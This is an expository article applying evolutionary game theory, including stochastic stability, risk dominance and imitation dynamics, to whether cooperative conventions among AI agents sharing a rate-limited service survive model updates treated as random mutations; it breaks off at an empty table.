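# Rare mutations as a model of how retraining affects cooperative conventions among AI agents

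## What is a cooperative convention among AI agents, and what does an update change?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each member of a group does best to follow as long as enough others do, where the group could have followed a different pattern instead. Driving on the right is the usual example. Evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population, has exact results on which conventions last when members occasionally change their behaviour at random.

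AI agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, takes it and registers the outcome. When many agents deal with one another, they may settle into conventions too, some better for their users than others. The companies behind the agents occasionally replace the models with retrained or new ones. One could use the theory to predict whether cooperation among the agents will last by treating each replacement as another random change. How far this reasoning holds depends on what an agent consists of and what the mathematics assumes.

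### Assistants on a shared service

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this problem. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online service, and the provider limits the rate of requests. An assistant can hold back, which keeps the service available, or take as much capacity as it can get. If too many take all they can, the provider slows everyone down. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no channel for agreeing on rules, and they act too fast for users to approve each decision.

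Grabbing capacity can also make the shortage worse. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for agents that share a service. It is meant to prevent a "thundering herd", in which agents that hit the limit each retry on their own and add to the load. Something similar has already happened on the open web. Willis and colleagues note that crawlers competing for training data accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

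A fleet here means all the deployed agents that interact with one another, whichever company made their models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which such agents fail to cooperate. In miscoordination they have the same goal, and in conflict their goals differ. The shared service involves a bit of both, because every user would like a service on which everybody holds back, but each assistant works only for its own user.

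### The Share-or-Guard game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number for how well the outcome serves the player or, in this case, the player's user. The shared service can be simplified to a game in which 100 agents meet in random pairs and each either shares capacity or guards it. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives the payoff of the agent in that row.

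| | The other agent shares | The other agent guards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 4 | 0 |
| Agent guards | x | 2 |

The letter x stands for the temptation: what a Guard gets out of meeting a Sharer. An agent's best response is the strategy that pays it most, given what the others do. Suppose that a share p of the others are Sharers. Sharing then earns 4p on average, and guarding earns xp + 2(1 − p). Sharing is the better choice when

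4p > xp + 2(1 − p), which rearranges to p > 2/(6 − x).

The threshold is 2/3 with a high temptation (x = 3) and 2/5 with a low one (x = 1). In a fleet where 60 per cent of agents share, sharing earns 2.4 in both cases. Guarding earns 2.6 at x = 3, so agents that follow their payoffs drift towards guarding. At x = 1 guarding earns only 1.4, so they drift towards sharing.

The number of agents that currently follow each strategy is the state of the fleet. Here the number of Sharers is enough to describe it, and it runs from 0 to 100. If every agent keeps moving to its best response and nothing disturbs the process, the fleet ends up all sharing or all guarding, depending on where it starts. The states that lead to a given convention form its basin of attraction. At x = 3 the basin of sharing begins at 67 Sharers and takes up about a third of the range. At x = 1 it begins at about 40 and takes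 up roughly three fifths. (An agent does not play against itself, which can blur the exact line by one agent.)

Both end points are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A lone Guard among Sharers gets x instead of 4, so it loses by deviating if x is below 4. A lone Sharer among Guards gets 0 instead of 2, whatever x is. In a third equilibrium, every agent shares with a probability exactly equal to the threshold, but this is not a candidate for a convention because the slightest push in either direction sends the fleet away from it. Sharing is the cooperative convention because everyone gets 4 when all share and only 2 when all guard.

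The philosopher David Lewis gave a stricter definition in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis requires common knowledge of the pattern (everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows, and so on), and each member must want the others to conform once nearly all do. Guarding at x = 3 fails the second condition because a Guard gets 3 from a Sharer but only 2 from another Guard. Sharing then fails too, because Lewis counts a pattern as a convention only if some rival pattern would also qualify.

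Seumas Miller raised a similar objection with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Miller argued that hunting stag looks like a convention even if hunting hare does not. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. For software, the looser definition is more practical because it depends on payoffs and not on what agents know about each other.

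### When sharing cannot be a convention

If x is 5, the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A Guard who meets a Sharer now gets 5, more than the 4 that each Sharer gets when two meet. Guarding yields 2 + 3p and sharing yields 4p, so guarding yields more at every possible p. The threshold formula gives 2, which is impossible because p is a fraction of the fleet and cannot exceed 1. All-guard is therefore the only equilibrium, and cooperation is not a convention, although every agent would be better off if all of them shared.

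There are ways around this, but they change the game. If the same two partners meet repeatedly, a rule such as "cooperate as long as the other does" can sustain itself, and the economist Robert Sugden counts such rules as conventions. Anonymous assistants on a shared service would struggle to use such a rule. Another way is to enforce cooperation. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, use "convention" for a restriction of all agents to one strategy, which a central authority enforces once every agent has accepted it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector can end up with as little as −2, while restricting everyone to cooperation guarantees each agent 1, so accepting the restriction is rational. A provider that enforces strict quotas is an authority of this kind. The Share-or-Guard game models what agents do without enforcement.

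The assumption that a real service has a temptation below 4 needs defending, and other researchers have modelled shared capacity differently. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents request units of a resource with a fixed capacity, and an overload penalises everyone who made a request. The best response is to do the opposite of the crowd, so an agent should request if all the others hold back, which means universal restraint is not an equilibrium.

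Willis and colleagues use games of both kinds. In their public goods game, played in groups of four, a contributor gets back half of each unit contributed, so a player does best in any single round by contributing nothing. In their collective risk game, players receive a benefit of 2 only if at least half the group gives up 1 each, so a player whose contribution would complete the quota does best to contribute. This game has a cooperative equilibrium and another in which nobody contributes. Share-or-Guard resembles the collective risk game in this respect. It suits a service where the costs of grabbing, such as paying for failed retries or idle reserved capacity, exceed what the grabber takes from its restrained neighbours.

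### Random change and the long run

A fleet that has reached a convention stays in it unless disturbed. Random changes can move the fleet out of the convention, and the standard tool for describing this is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state.

Suppose a fleet has only two states, all-share and all-guard. Each week, all-share has a 1 per cent chance of switching to all-guard, and all-guard has a 3 per cent chance of switching to all-share. The stationary distribution is the share of time that the process spends in each state in the long run. The flows between the two states must balance, so the share of time in all-share times 0.01 equals the share of time in all-guard times 0.03. The fleet therefore spends 75 per cent of its time in all-share and 25 per cent in all-guard, whichever state it started in.

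The starting point still matters for a while. After 52 weeks, the probability that a fleet is sharing is 78 per cent if it began in all-share and 66 per cent if it began in all-guard. If both kinds of breakdown are ten times rarer, the stationary distribution is still 75 to 25, but the two probabilities after a year are 95 and 14 per cent. So even an exact long-run distribution can be of little use for predicting the fleet's state next year.

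Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a richer process of this type, in which strategies that currently do well gain followers while mutations keep disturbing the population. An agent's response rule turns what it remembers or observes into its next choice, and a mutation is a change of strategy that this rule would not have produced. In Share-or-Guard, the rule might be "do what would have had the highest payoff against the agents met so far", and a mutation would be a Sharer that guards when the rule would have it share. They found that ongoing mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run. In simple games, the sizes of the basins determine which equilibria survive.

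### What an update replaces

Applying any of this to a fleet requires knowing what changes when an agent gets a new model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, a harness (the software that runs the loop of planning and acting) and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. The following breakdown of an assistant on the shared service adds the operator's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt.

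| Part of the agent | Its role | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers that determine what the model produces from a given text, including the choice to share or guard | Replaced |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, for example to slow down when the service is busy | Same text, new reader |
| Memory | Records of earlier dealings with other agents | Same records, new reader |
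| Tools and harness | The code that sends requests, with any built-in cap on retries | Unchanged |

An operator may also rewrite the prompt or the tools on the same day, but that is a separate change with separate effects. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a triple (M, Σ, P) of model, external state and interaction protocol. A model transition replaces only the model, giving (M′, Σ, P). Operators often assume that behaviour will carry over because the external state does. The team tested this assumption on decisions about following company rules and found that whether behaviour shifted depended on which two models were involved.

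Memory matters most for conventions because it holds an agent's experience of the others. It can build up over months or years, while models change much sooner, so a new model often inherits the old one's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026) warn in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* that the new model may interpret those notes differently. Inherited memory can also help continuity. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that a model which takes over another's full history tends to pick up some of its predecessor's ways of reasoning and acting. After an update, the new weights and the old memory may therefore favour different behaviour.

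### The proposed analogy

In this analogy, each deployed agent corresponds to a player and each update to a mutation. Selection, the process that moves a population towards strategies that currently do well, corresponds to what happens between updates, as agents' memories fill up and users adjust their settings in response to results.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by two "genes": which of three language models it uses, and whether its instructions are Collective or Selfish. In every generation the assistants play, and each user compares results with one randomly chosen peer. The better the peer did, the more likely the user is to copy that peer's set-up. Each gene then has a 0.25 per cent chance of being swapped for a random alternative, which comes to two or three swaps per generation across the population. A change of model is thus a mutation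 in this simulation, and the researchers programmed it to be small, random and independent of other changes.

Real updates are not guaranteed to meet the theorems' assumptions. For the theorems to carry over, updates that change behaviour would have to be rare compared with the pace at which agents adapt. They would also have to affect few agents at a time, and each agent independently. Finally, they would have to be undirected, about as likely to turn a Guard into a Sharer as the reverse, and leave the response rule unchanged.

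Whether agents change independently matters a great deal here. At x = 3, a fleet of 100 Sharers leaves the basin of sharing when 34 of them turn into Guards. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of turning in a given week, the chance that exactly 34 turn in the same week is below one in 10^40. If those 34 agents run on the same model, a single update can turn them all. Reid and colleagues make the general point that when agents are started from one specification, a flaw in it can recur identically across the whole population. Developers retrain models to change their behaviour in some intended way, so there is no reason to expect the effects on sharing and guarding to cancel out.

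The condition that an update leave the response rule unchanged is easier to overlook. Suppose an agent remembers that 70 of its last 100 partners shared, and x = 3. The old model shares, since 70 per cent is above the threshold. If the new model guards a few times and then returns to sharing on the same evidence, the update has acted like a mutation, which the theory covers. But the new model might share only when 90 per cent of its partners do. It will then keep guarding in a fleet where sharing has the higher payoff, and ordinary adaptation will not return it to sharing. If many agents receive that model, the basins of attraction shift, and a calculation based on the old ones no longer describes the fleet.

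## How do rare random mutations select one convention?

Until 1990, the usual test of whether a behaviour could last was evolutionary stability, a concept from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants dies out when everyone else plays that strategy. Both sharing and guarding pass this test, because a lone deviant loses under either convention, so the test cannot show which one will prevail. It also covers only a single batch of mutants, whereas mutations in a fleet keep arriving and several may occasionally coincide.

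Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, proposed a criterion for stability under continual random disturbance. If every agent mutates with a small probability ε in each period, the population can eventually get from any state to any other. It therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state over the long run. The stochastically stable states are those whose share does not approach zero as ε approaches zero.

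When ε is tiny but positive, the population usually spends almost all of its time in one convention. If ε were zero from the outset, the convention would depend entirely on the population's history. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) gives an equivalent definition of stochastically stable states that is easier to picture. For any share of time below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent, there is a mutation rate below which the population spends at least that share in these states.

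### Ten students and two computer systems

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath and colleagues worked out what this criterion selects in two-strategy games, using three assumptions about behaviour. The first is inertia, which means that only some players reconsider their strategy in a given period. The second is myopia, which means that those who reconsider choose what is best against the others' current play, without forecasting what the others will do next. The third is occasional mutation. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, lists several things a mutation could stand for, including a slip, a deliberate experiment and the arrival of a newcomer who does not know the history.

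Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly like this. *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2019) reviews a laboratory experiment by Mäs and Nax in which the vast majority of decisions were myopic best responses. But participants deviated less often when deviating reduced their payoff more, so a single mutation rate for all situations is a simplification.

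Mailath and colleagues use the example of a dormitory with ten students, each of whom owns one of two incompatible computer systems. Students meet at random and can work together only if their systems match. Two users of the first system get a payoff of 2 each, two users of the second get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. A student does better with the first system if more than a third of the other nine students use it, which means at least four.

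Suppose that everyone uses the second system. If three students switch by mutation, the rest are indifferent between the two systems. If four switch, the rest prefer the first system, and the whole dormitory follows without further mutation. It takes seven mutations to move the dormitory from the first system to the second. After six, each of the four remaining users of the first system still has three fellow users among the nine other students and is indifferent. After seven, each of the last three has only two and prefers to switch too.

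### From counting mutations to shares of time

Because students mutate independently, the probability that a particular group of four all mutate in the same week is ε⁴. There are 210 ways to pick four students out of ten, so the weekly chance of leaving the second system is about 210ε⁴ when ε is small. The chance of leaving the first is about 120ε⁷. Balancing the two flows, as in the earlier two-state example, gives

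time on the second system ÷ time on the first ≈ 120ε⁷ ÷ 210ε⁴ ≈ 0.57ε³.

This ratio goes to zero as ε does, so in the limit the dormitory spends all of its long-run time on the first system. The next table gives exact values for two mutation rates, assuming that mutants who fail to tip the dormitory switch back by the following week.

| Chance that a student mutates in a week | Average wait before the dormitory leaves the second system | Long-run share of time on the second system |
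|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 78 weeks | 0.07 per cent |
| 1 per cent | about 500,000 weeks | 0.00006 per cent |

If students adjust more slowly, mutants can accumulate over several weeks. That changes the factors 210 and 120 but not the exponents 4 and 7, which determine the convention selected as ε approaches zero. A difference of one mutation would be enough, but ε would have to be smaller for the winning convention to dominate to the same degree.

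### Sharing and guarding

The same count applies to the Share-or-Guard game with 100 agents that usually play a best response. At x = 3, the basin of sharing begins at 67 Sharers, so leaving all-guard takes 67 mutations, while leaving all-share takes only 34. At x = 1, agents are indifferent at exactly 40 Sharers. If indifferent agents keep their current action, the fleet tips towards guarding at 39 Sharers and towards sharing at 41.

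| | x = 3 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations that end sharing | 34 | 61 |
| Mutations that restore sharing | 67 | 41 |
| Time in the losing convention, relative to the winner, shrinks like | ε³³ | ε²⁰ |
| Stochastically stable convention | All guard | All share |

At x = 3 the fleet spends nearly all of its long-run time in a convention where each agent earns 2, although each would earn 4 in another. Mailath and colleagues proved that, in general, mutation in a large enough population selects the risk-dominant convention, the one with the larger basin of attraction. An equivalent test, from the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, is which action earns more on average against a partner who chooses between sharing and guarding by coin flip. Sharing earns 2, while guarding earns 2.5 at x = 3 and 1.5 at x = 1.

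Each agent compares its own two strategies given what the others are doing now, not the two conventions, so the payoff of 4 does not protect sharing. How hard a convention is to dislodge depends on how much a lone deviant loses. At x = 3, a Sharer who turns Guard among Sharers loses 1, while a Guard who turns Sharer among Guards loses 2, so guarding is harder to dislodge. At x = 1, the first loss rises to 3 and sharing is harder to dislodge. The same conflict appears in the stag hunt that Miękisz (2018) uses as an example in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*. Half a stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, even though both hunters would be better off with the stag.

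The dormitory is a favorable example in this respect because both systems have the same worst outcome, a payoff of zero. Mailath and colleagues showed that under this condition the convention with the higher payoff is always selected. Share-or-Guard with x = 0 is the dormitory game with every payoff doubled. When x is above 0, a Guard earns something from a Sharer and the guarantee no longer applies, although sharing stays risk-dominant until x reaches 2. These results assume that agents play best responses, and agents that imitate successful others can settle on a different convention.

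### Three or more conventions

With three conventions, the easiest route from one to another may lead through the third, so comparing two exits is not enough. Young therefore uses a diagram with a point for each convention and an arrow from every point to every other. Each arrow's resistance is the number of mutations the move takes. A tree for a given convention is a set of arrows in which every other convention has exactly one outgoing arrow and following the arrows always leads to the given one. A tree's resistance is the sum of its arrows' resistances. The stochastically stable convention is the one that has the tree with the lowest resistance overall.

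This follows from an exact formula for Markov chains. A state's long-run share of time is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities along its arrows. A move that takes k mutations has a probability of order ε^k, so a tree's product is of order ε raised to its total number of mutations. As ε shrinks, the tree with the fewest mutations outweighs all the others.

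Young's example is about who controls property in a marriage. The man may own everything, the woman may own everything, or they may own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the other spouse 1, joint owners get 3 each, and a couple who cannot agree get nothing. Resistance here is the share of one sex that has to demand the new arrangement by mistake before the other sex does better by going along. Suppose the norm is that the man owns everything, but a share q of men propose joint ownership. A woman can then expect 3q from agreeing to joint ownership and 1 − q from following the norm, so women switch once q exceeds 1/4.

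| From | To man owns | To joint ownership | To woman owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man owns | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Joint ownership | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| Woman owns | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

There are nine trees, three for each norm. The tree with the smallest total for joint ownership goes from "man owns" to "woman owns" at 1/6 and from there to joint ownership at 1/4, which adds up to 5/12. Its mirror image has the same total. For either kind of sole ownership, the smallest total is 3/8 + 1/6, or 13/24. Rare mutations therefore select joint ownership, although all three norms give a couple the same combined payoff of 6. Young's explanation is that a norm with extreme payoffs leaves one group so dissatisfied that a few mutations are enough to make it try something else.

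Young also proves that in games of this kind the selected convention is always efficient, meaning that no other convention would be better for every group. This result is more favourable to cooperation than the one for Share-or-Guard, but it depends on the assumption that people who fail to agree all get nothing. In Share-or-Guard, however, a Guard who meets a Sharer at x = 3 gets 3.

### Radius and coradius

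The number of trees grows quickly with the number of conventions. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) gives a shortcut using two numbers. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number needed to get into the basin from the worst starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable. For sharing at x = 1, the radius is 61 and the coradius is 41, the same numbers as in the earlier count.

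The test is more useful with three strategies. Weidenholzer discusses a game of Young's with the following payoffs for the row player.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A gives the highest payoff and is risk-dominant in pairwise comparisons with B and C, yet B is selected when every agent meets every other. In a population of 101, leaving B takes 40 mutations from B to A. Moving from A to B would take 60 mutations if agents switched directly to B, but it takes only 38 if they switch to C. An agent who stays with A then earns 4.96 on average, while B earns 5 against any mixture of A and C, so the remaining A players move to B and the C players soon follow. B's radius of 40 exceeds its coradius of 38, so B is stochastically stable.

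Kim and Wong turned this possibility into an objection to the whole method, which Weidenholzer illustrates with a small game. An A player gets 3 against A and 2 against B, a B player gets 4 against B and 0 against A, and A is risk-dominant. The game then adds a destructive strategy C, which takes 2W from an A player, W from a B player and 3W from its own user. No agent would choose C deliberately. But if W is above 294 in a population of 100, a single mutant playing C makes B the best response for everyone else. One mutation is then enough to move the population from A to B, while leaving B takes more than one, so the method predicts B. Counting mutations can therefore give the wrong prediction if the model leaves out a behaviour that is rare and very damaging. In a fleet, an agent might occasionally crash the shared service, which would have this effect if the crash hurt Sharers and Guards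 unequally.

Ellison's second contribution concerns changes that happen in stages. He gives the example of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations, the first of which gives it a flap of skin. If a mouse with a flap cannot survive, both mutations must happen together, and the wait is of order 1/ε². If it can survive, the second mutation may come much later, and the wait is only of order 1/ε. When ε is one in a thousand, the wait is about a million periods in the first case and a few thousand in the second. The modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each resting place along the way. A convention is also stochastically stable if its radius exceeds its modified coradius. Both versions of the test can be inconclusive, in which case the tree method can still be used.

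### How long the selection takes

If leaving a convention takes k simultaneous mutations, the expected wait is of order 1/εᵏ. When everyone meets everyone, k is a fixed fraction of the population, so the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a fleet of 100 at x = 1 that starts in all-guard, 41 agents have to mutate together before the fleet can move to sharing, the convention the theory selects. If each agent mutates with a probability of 1 per cent a week and mistaken agents correct themselves by the next week, the average wait is about 10⁵⁴ weeks. At 10 per cent a week, it is about 40 trillion years. A fleet of ten agents needs only five mutations, so its average wait at 10 per cent a week is about twelve years.

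Mailath and colleagues saw the problem themselves. According to Weidenholzer, their example was the QWERTY keyboard, which many regard as inefficient but which has so many users that people switching independently are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that play in a large population with uniform matching depends largely on history. For a large fleet whose agents meet at random and mutate independently, the best forecast for the next few years is therefore that it will keep its current convention, even if a different one is stochastically stable.

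Stochastic stability holds the number of players fixed and lets the mutation rate go to zero. Miękisz warns that if the rate is instead fixed and the population is large, every individual state becomes improbable. Even with only 100 agents and a mutation rate of 1 per cent a week, a fleet that keeps to sharing has no mutants in only about 37 per cent of weeks. This is usually harmless because the fleet stays close to the convention. But Miękisz describes three-strategy games between neighbours in which the population rarely plays the stochastically stable strategy unless mutations are extremely rare.

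### Change that spreads between neighbours

The waits become much shorter if agents interact with only a few others. Ellison (1993) placed players on a ring, where each interacts with the k nearest players on each side. A risk-dominant strategy is a player's best response when at least half of their neighbours play it, so a small cluster of players using it can grow until it covers the ring.

Suppose the 100 agents at x = 1 stand on such a ring, with two neighbours on each side, and all of them guard. Two adjacent agents mutate into Sharers. The Guard next to them now has two Sharers among its four neighbours, which is above the threshold of 2/5, so it switches when it next reconsiders. Each mutant has only one sharing neighbour, so it would go back to guarding if it reconsidered first. Inertia can delay this long enough for the Guard to switch. Once three adjacent agents share, each has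 at least two sharing neighbours, and the block can only grow. At a mutation rate of 1 per cent a week, an adjacent pair of mutants appears about once in two years, though some pairs revert before anyone joins them.

The wait is of order 1/εᵏ, where k is now the number of neighbours on one side, so a larger ring does not lengthen it. Sharing is also hard to dislodge, because any three adjacent Sharers can win back the rest. Ending it takes at least one mutation for every three agents, or 33 on this ring. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2015), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, call convergence fast when it has both properties, meaning that the population reaches a set of states in a time that stays bounded regardless of the number of players, and leaves that set slowly.

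Local interaction speeds up selection whichever convention is favoured. At x = 3, guarding is risk-dominant, and two adjacent Guards on the same ring are enough to start a spread that ends sharing everywhere. If agents met at random, it would take 34 Guards. A cooperative convention that is not risk-dominant may therefore survive longer in a large, well-mixed fleet than in one where each agent deals with a few regular partners.

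How a convention spreads also depends on the shape of the network. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, a cluster does not spread by itself. With the dormitory payoffs, four students in a square who use the better system keep using it even when everyone around them uses the other. But none of the surrounding students wants to switch, because each has only one neighbour in the square. The square grows gradually through further single mutations at its edge. Weidenholzer reports a wait of order 1/ε², again independent of the population's size. In the meantime, both conventions coexist.

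With three strategies, moving to a network can change which one wins. In Young's game with strategies A, B and C, B wins if everyone meets everyone, but A wins on a ring where each player has one neighbour on either side. On the ring, a single A player can convert a population of B players, and no single mutation can undo A. The short waits on a ring therefore can't be used to defend a prediction made for a population where everyone meets everyone, except in special cases such as two-strategy games, where the two models always agree. Arieli and Young note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that research on networks and convergence times has mostly studied such very simple games.

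The assistants on the shared service are anonymous and meet at random, so the argument from neighbours does not help them much. Kreindler and Young (2013), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection*, show that selection can also be fast in a fully mixed population if deviations are common enough to make the losing convention unstable. With the uniform mutations used here and x = 1, agents would have to choose at random in more than 80 per cent of their decisions for chance alone to keep the number of Sharers above 40. Stochastic stability was designed for much rarer mutations. The long waits also depend on agents mutating independently, and a shock that changed 41 of them at once would remove the need to wait for enough mutations to coincide.

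## What changes when agents copy successful agents?

Best-responding agents have to know the payoffs and what the others are doing. Users of AI assistants may simply copy one another's set-ups, as in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. Nobody can copy a strategy that has died out, so a fleet in which everyone shares, or everyone guards, stays that way until a mutation occurs. Since users sometimes copy a set-up that is no better than their own, a single mutant's strategy can spread through the whole fleet by luck, without a second mutation.

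In the long run, such a fleet settles into a mutation-selection equilibrium, the stationary distribution produced by copying and mutation together. If mutations are rare, one can calculate this distribution from the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy spreads to the whole fleet.

### Two copying rules

The Moran process comes from population genetics. In each step, one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a randomly picked agent. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) defines fitness as 1 − w + wπ, where π is the agent's payoff and w is the strength of selection. At w = 0 payoffs don't affect fitness, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff.

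Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use a rule that is closer to what users of AI assistants might do. A random agent compares its payoff with that of another random agent and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(other's payoff − own payoff))).

This is called the Fermi rule, after a function from physics. The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50 per cent whatever the two agents earn. If the other agent earns 1 more, the chance is 52 per cent at β = 0.1 and 73 per cent at β = 1. At very high β, agents copy only those who do better.

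The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues add up an agent's payoffs from all its partners, while the calculations below use the average. In a fleet of ten, each agent has nine partners, so a β of 0.1 applied to sums has the same effect as a β of 0.9 applied to averages.

### The chance that one mutant takes over

Let φᵢ be the probability that a fleet of N agents, i of them Sharers, ends up all sharing. Then φ₀ = 0 and φ_N = 1. In one step the number of Sharers can rise by one, with probability Tᵢ⁺, fall by one, with probability Tᵢ⁻, or stay the same. So φᵢ must equal the average of φ over these three outcomes, which rearranges to

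φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁), where γᵢ = Tᵢ⁻ / Tᵢ⁺.

Each gap between neighbouring values is thus γᵢ times the previous gap. The first gap is φ₁, and all N gaps together must add up to 1. Hence

φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁).

If payoffs have no influence, every γ is 1 and the mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Under the Fermi rule, γᵢ = e^(−βDᵢ), where Dᵢ is how much more a Sharer earns than a Guard when there are i Sharers. The chance of picking a Sharer and a Guard for comparison cancels out because it is the same whether the number of Sharers rises or falls.

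By the same derivation, the chance that a lone Guard takes over a fleet of Sharers is φ₁ multiplied by all the γs from γ₁ to γ_N₋₁. So the ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends only on the sum of the payoff differences at the intermediate mixes of Guards and Sharers.

### Sharing and guarding among ten agents

With ten agents, i of them Sharers, a Sharer earns 4(i − 1)/9 on average and a Guard earns (xi + 2(9 − i))/9. The difference is

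Dᵢ = ((6 − x)i − 22) / 9.

Summed from i = 1 to 9, this is 8 − 5x, which is −7 at x = 3 and +3 at x = 1. Suppose mutations in both directions are equally common and so rare that the fleet is nearly always uniform. The flows between all-share and all-guard must then balance, as in the earlier two-state example, so the long-run odds equal the ratio of the fixation probabilities. The odds are e^(7β) to 1 for all-guard at x = 3 and e^(3β) to 1 for all-share at x = 1.

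| | x = 3, β = 0.1 | x = 3, β = 1 | x = 1, β = 0.1 | x = 1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lone Guard takes over | 11.3% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.02% |
| Chance that a lone Sharer takes over | 5.6% | 0.01% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Long-run time in all-guard | 66.8% | 99.9% | 42.6% | 4.7% |
| Long-run time in all-share | 33.2% | 0.1% | 57.4% | 95.3% |

At x = 3, a lone Guard earns 3 while the Sharers earn 3.56, so copying favours sharing at first. Guarding still spreads from that one agent to the whole group more often than the 10 per cent expected by chance, because Guards earn more than Sharers once three of the ten agents guard.

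Under weak selection, the fleet divides its time between the two conventions, and it still spends a large share in the less favoured one as the mutation rate goes to zero. In the best-response model, that share would vanish. Both conventions are therefore technically stochastically stable here, and the share of time the fleet spends in each is what matters.

Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, but it would make no difference to an agent that plays best responses. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models ignore the scale of payoffs. Five commercial models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales, making 200,000 decisions. Cooperation shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the overall pattern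 differed from an evolutionary baseline. The experiment measured how models play, not how users copy one another, so it cannot supply a value of β for a fleet. It does suggest that assuming a single β for agents running on different models would be crude.

For a fleet of N agents, the odds of all-share to all-guard are e^(β(N(1 − x/2) − 2)). The final 2 is subtracted because agents do not meet themselves, so each Sharer misses out on a partner worth 4 and each Guard on one worth only 2. The odds favour sharing when x is below 2 − 4/N, which is 1.6 for ten agents and 1.96 for 100. As the fleet grows, this threshold approaches the risk-dominance condition, x < 2, and the odds become more extreme. With 100 agents and β = 0.1, they are about 180 to 1 for guarding at x = 3 and 120 to 1 for sharing at x = 1.

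The choice of copying rule can also change which convention prevails. In a Moran process with w = 1, a lone Sharer among Guards has a payoff of 0, so its fitness is 0 and it never reproduces. No single mutant can restore sharing, so in the rare-mutation limit the population spends all its long-run time in all-guard, even at x = 1. This does not happen under weak selection, where the Fermi rule and the Moran process coincide, as Traulsen and colleagues note.

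### Three or more strategies

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that the same shortcut works for any number of strategies. They assume that without mutations, everyone always ends up using the same strategy. With mutations, such a uniform population produces a single mutant with probability proportional to ε, and two simultaneous mutants are negligibly rare in comparison.

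With K strategies, it is then enough to solve a Markov chain with K states, one for each uniform population. The probability of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the probability that a j mutant appears multiplied by the probability that it takes over. If this small chain has a single stationary distribution, the long-run shares of the full process converge to it as ε goes to zero. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof and extended the result to some processes in which some states cannot be reached from others.

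A fleet of 50 agents with three strategies has 1,326 possible states, and the theorem reduces them to three. The reduction works because a mutant's strategy nearly always dies out or takes over before the next mutation occurs. The share of time the population spends with two strategies present is of order ε, and the share with three is even smaller.

Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate the theorem with a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

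| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Each strategy is the best response to itself, so there are three possible conventions, and the third pays everyone most. All mutations are equally likely. The theorem gives these long-run shares of time:

| | All play 1 | All play 2 | All play 3 |
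|---|---|---|---|
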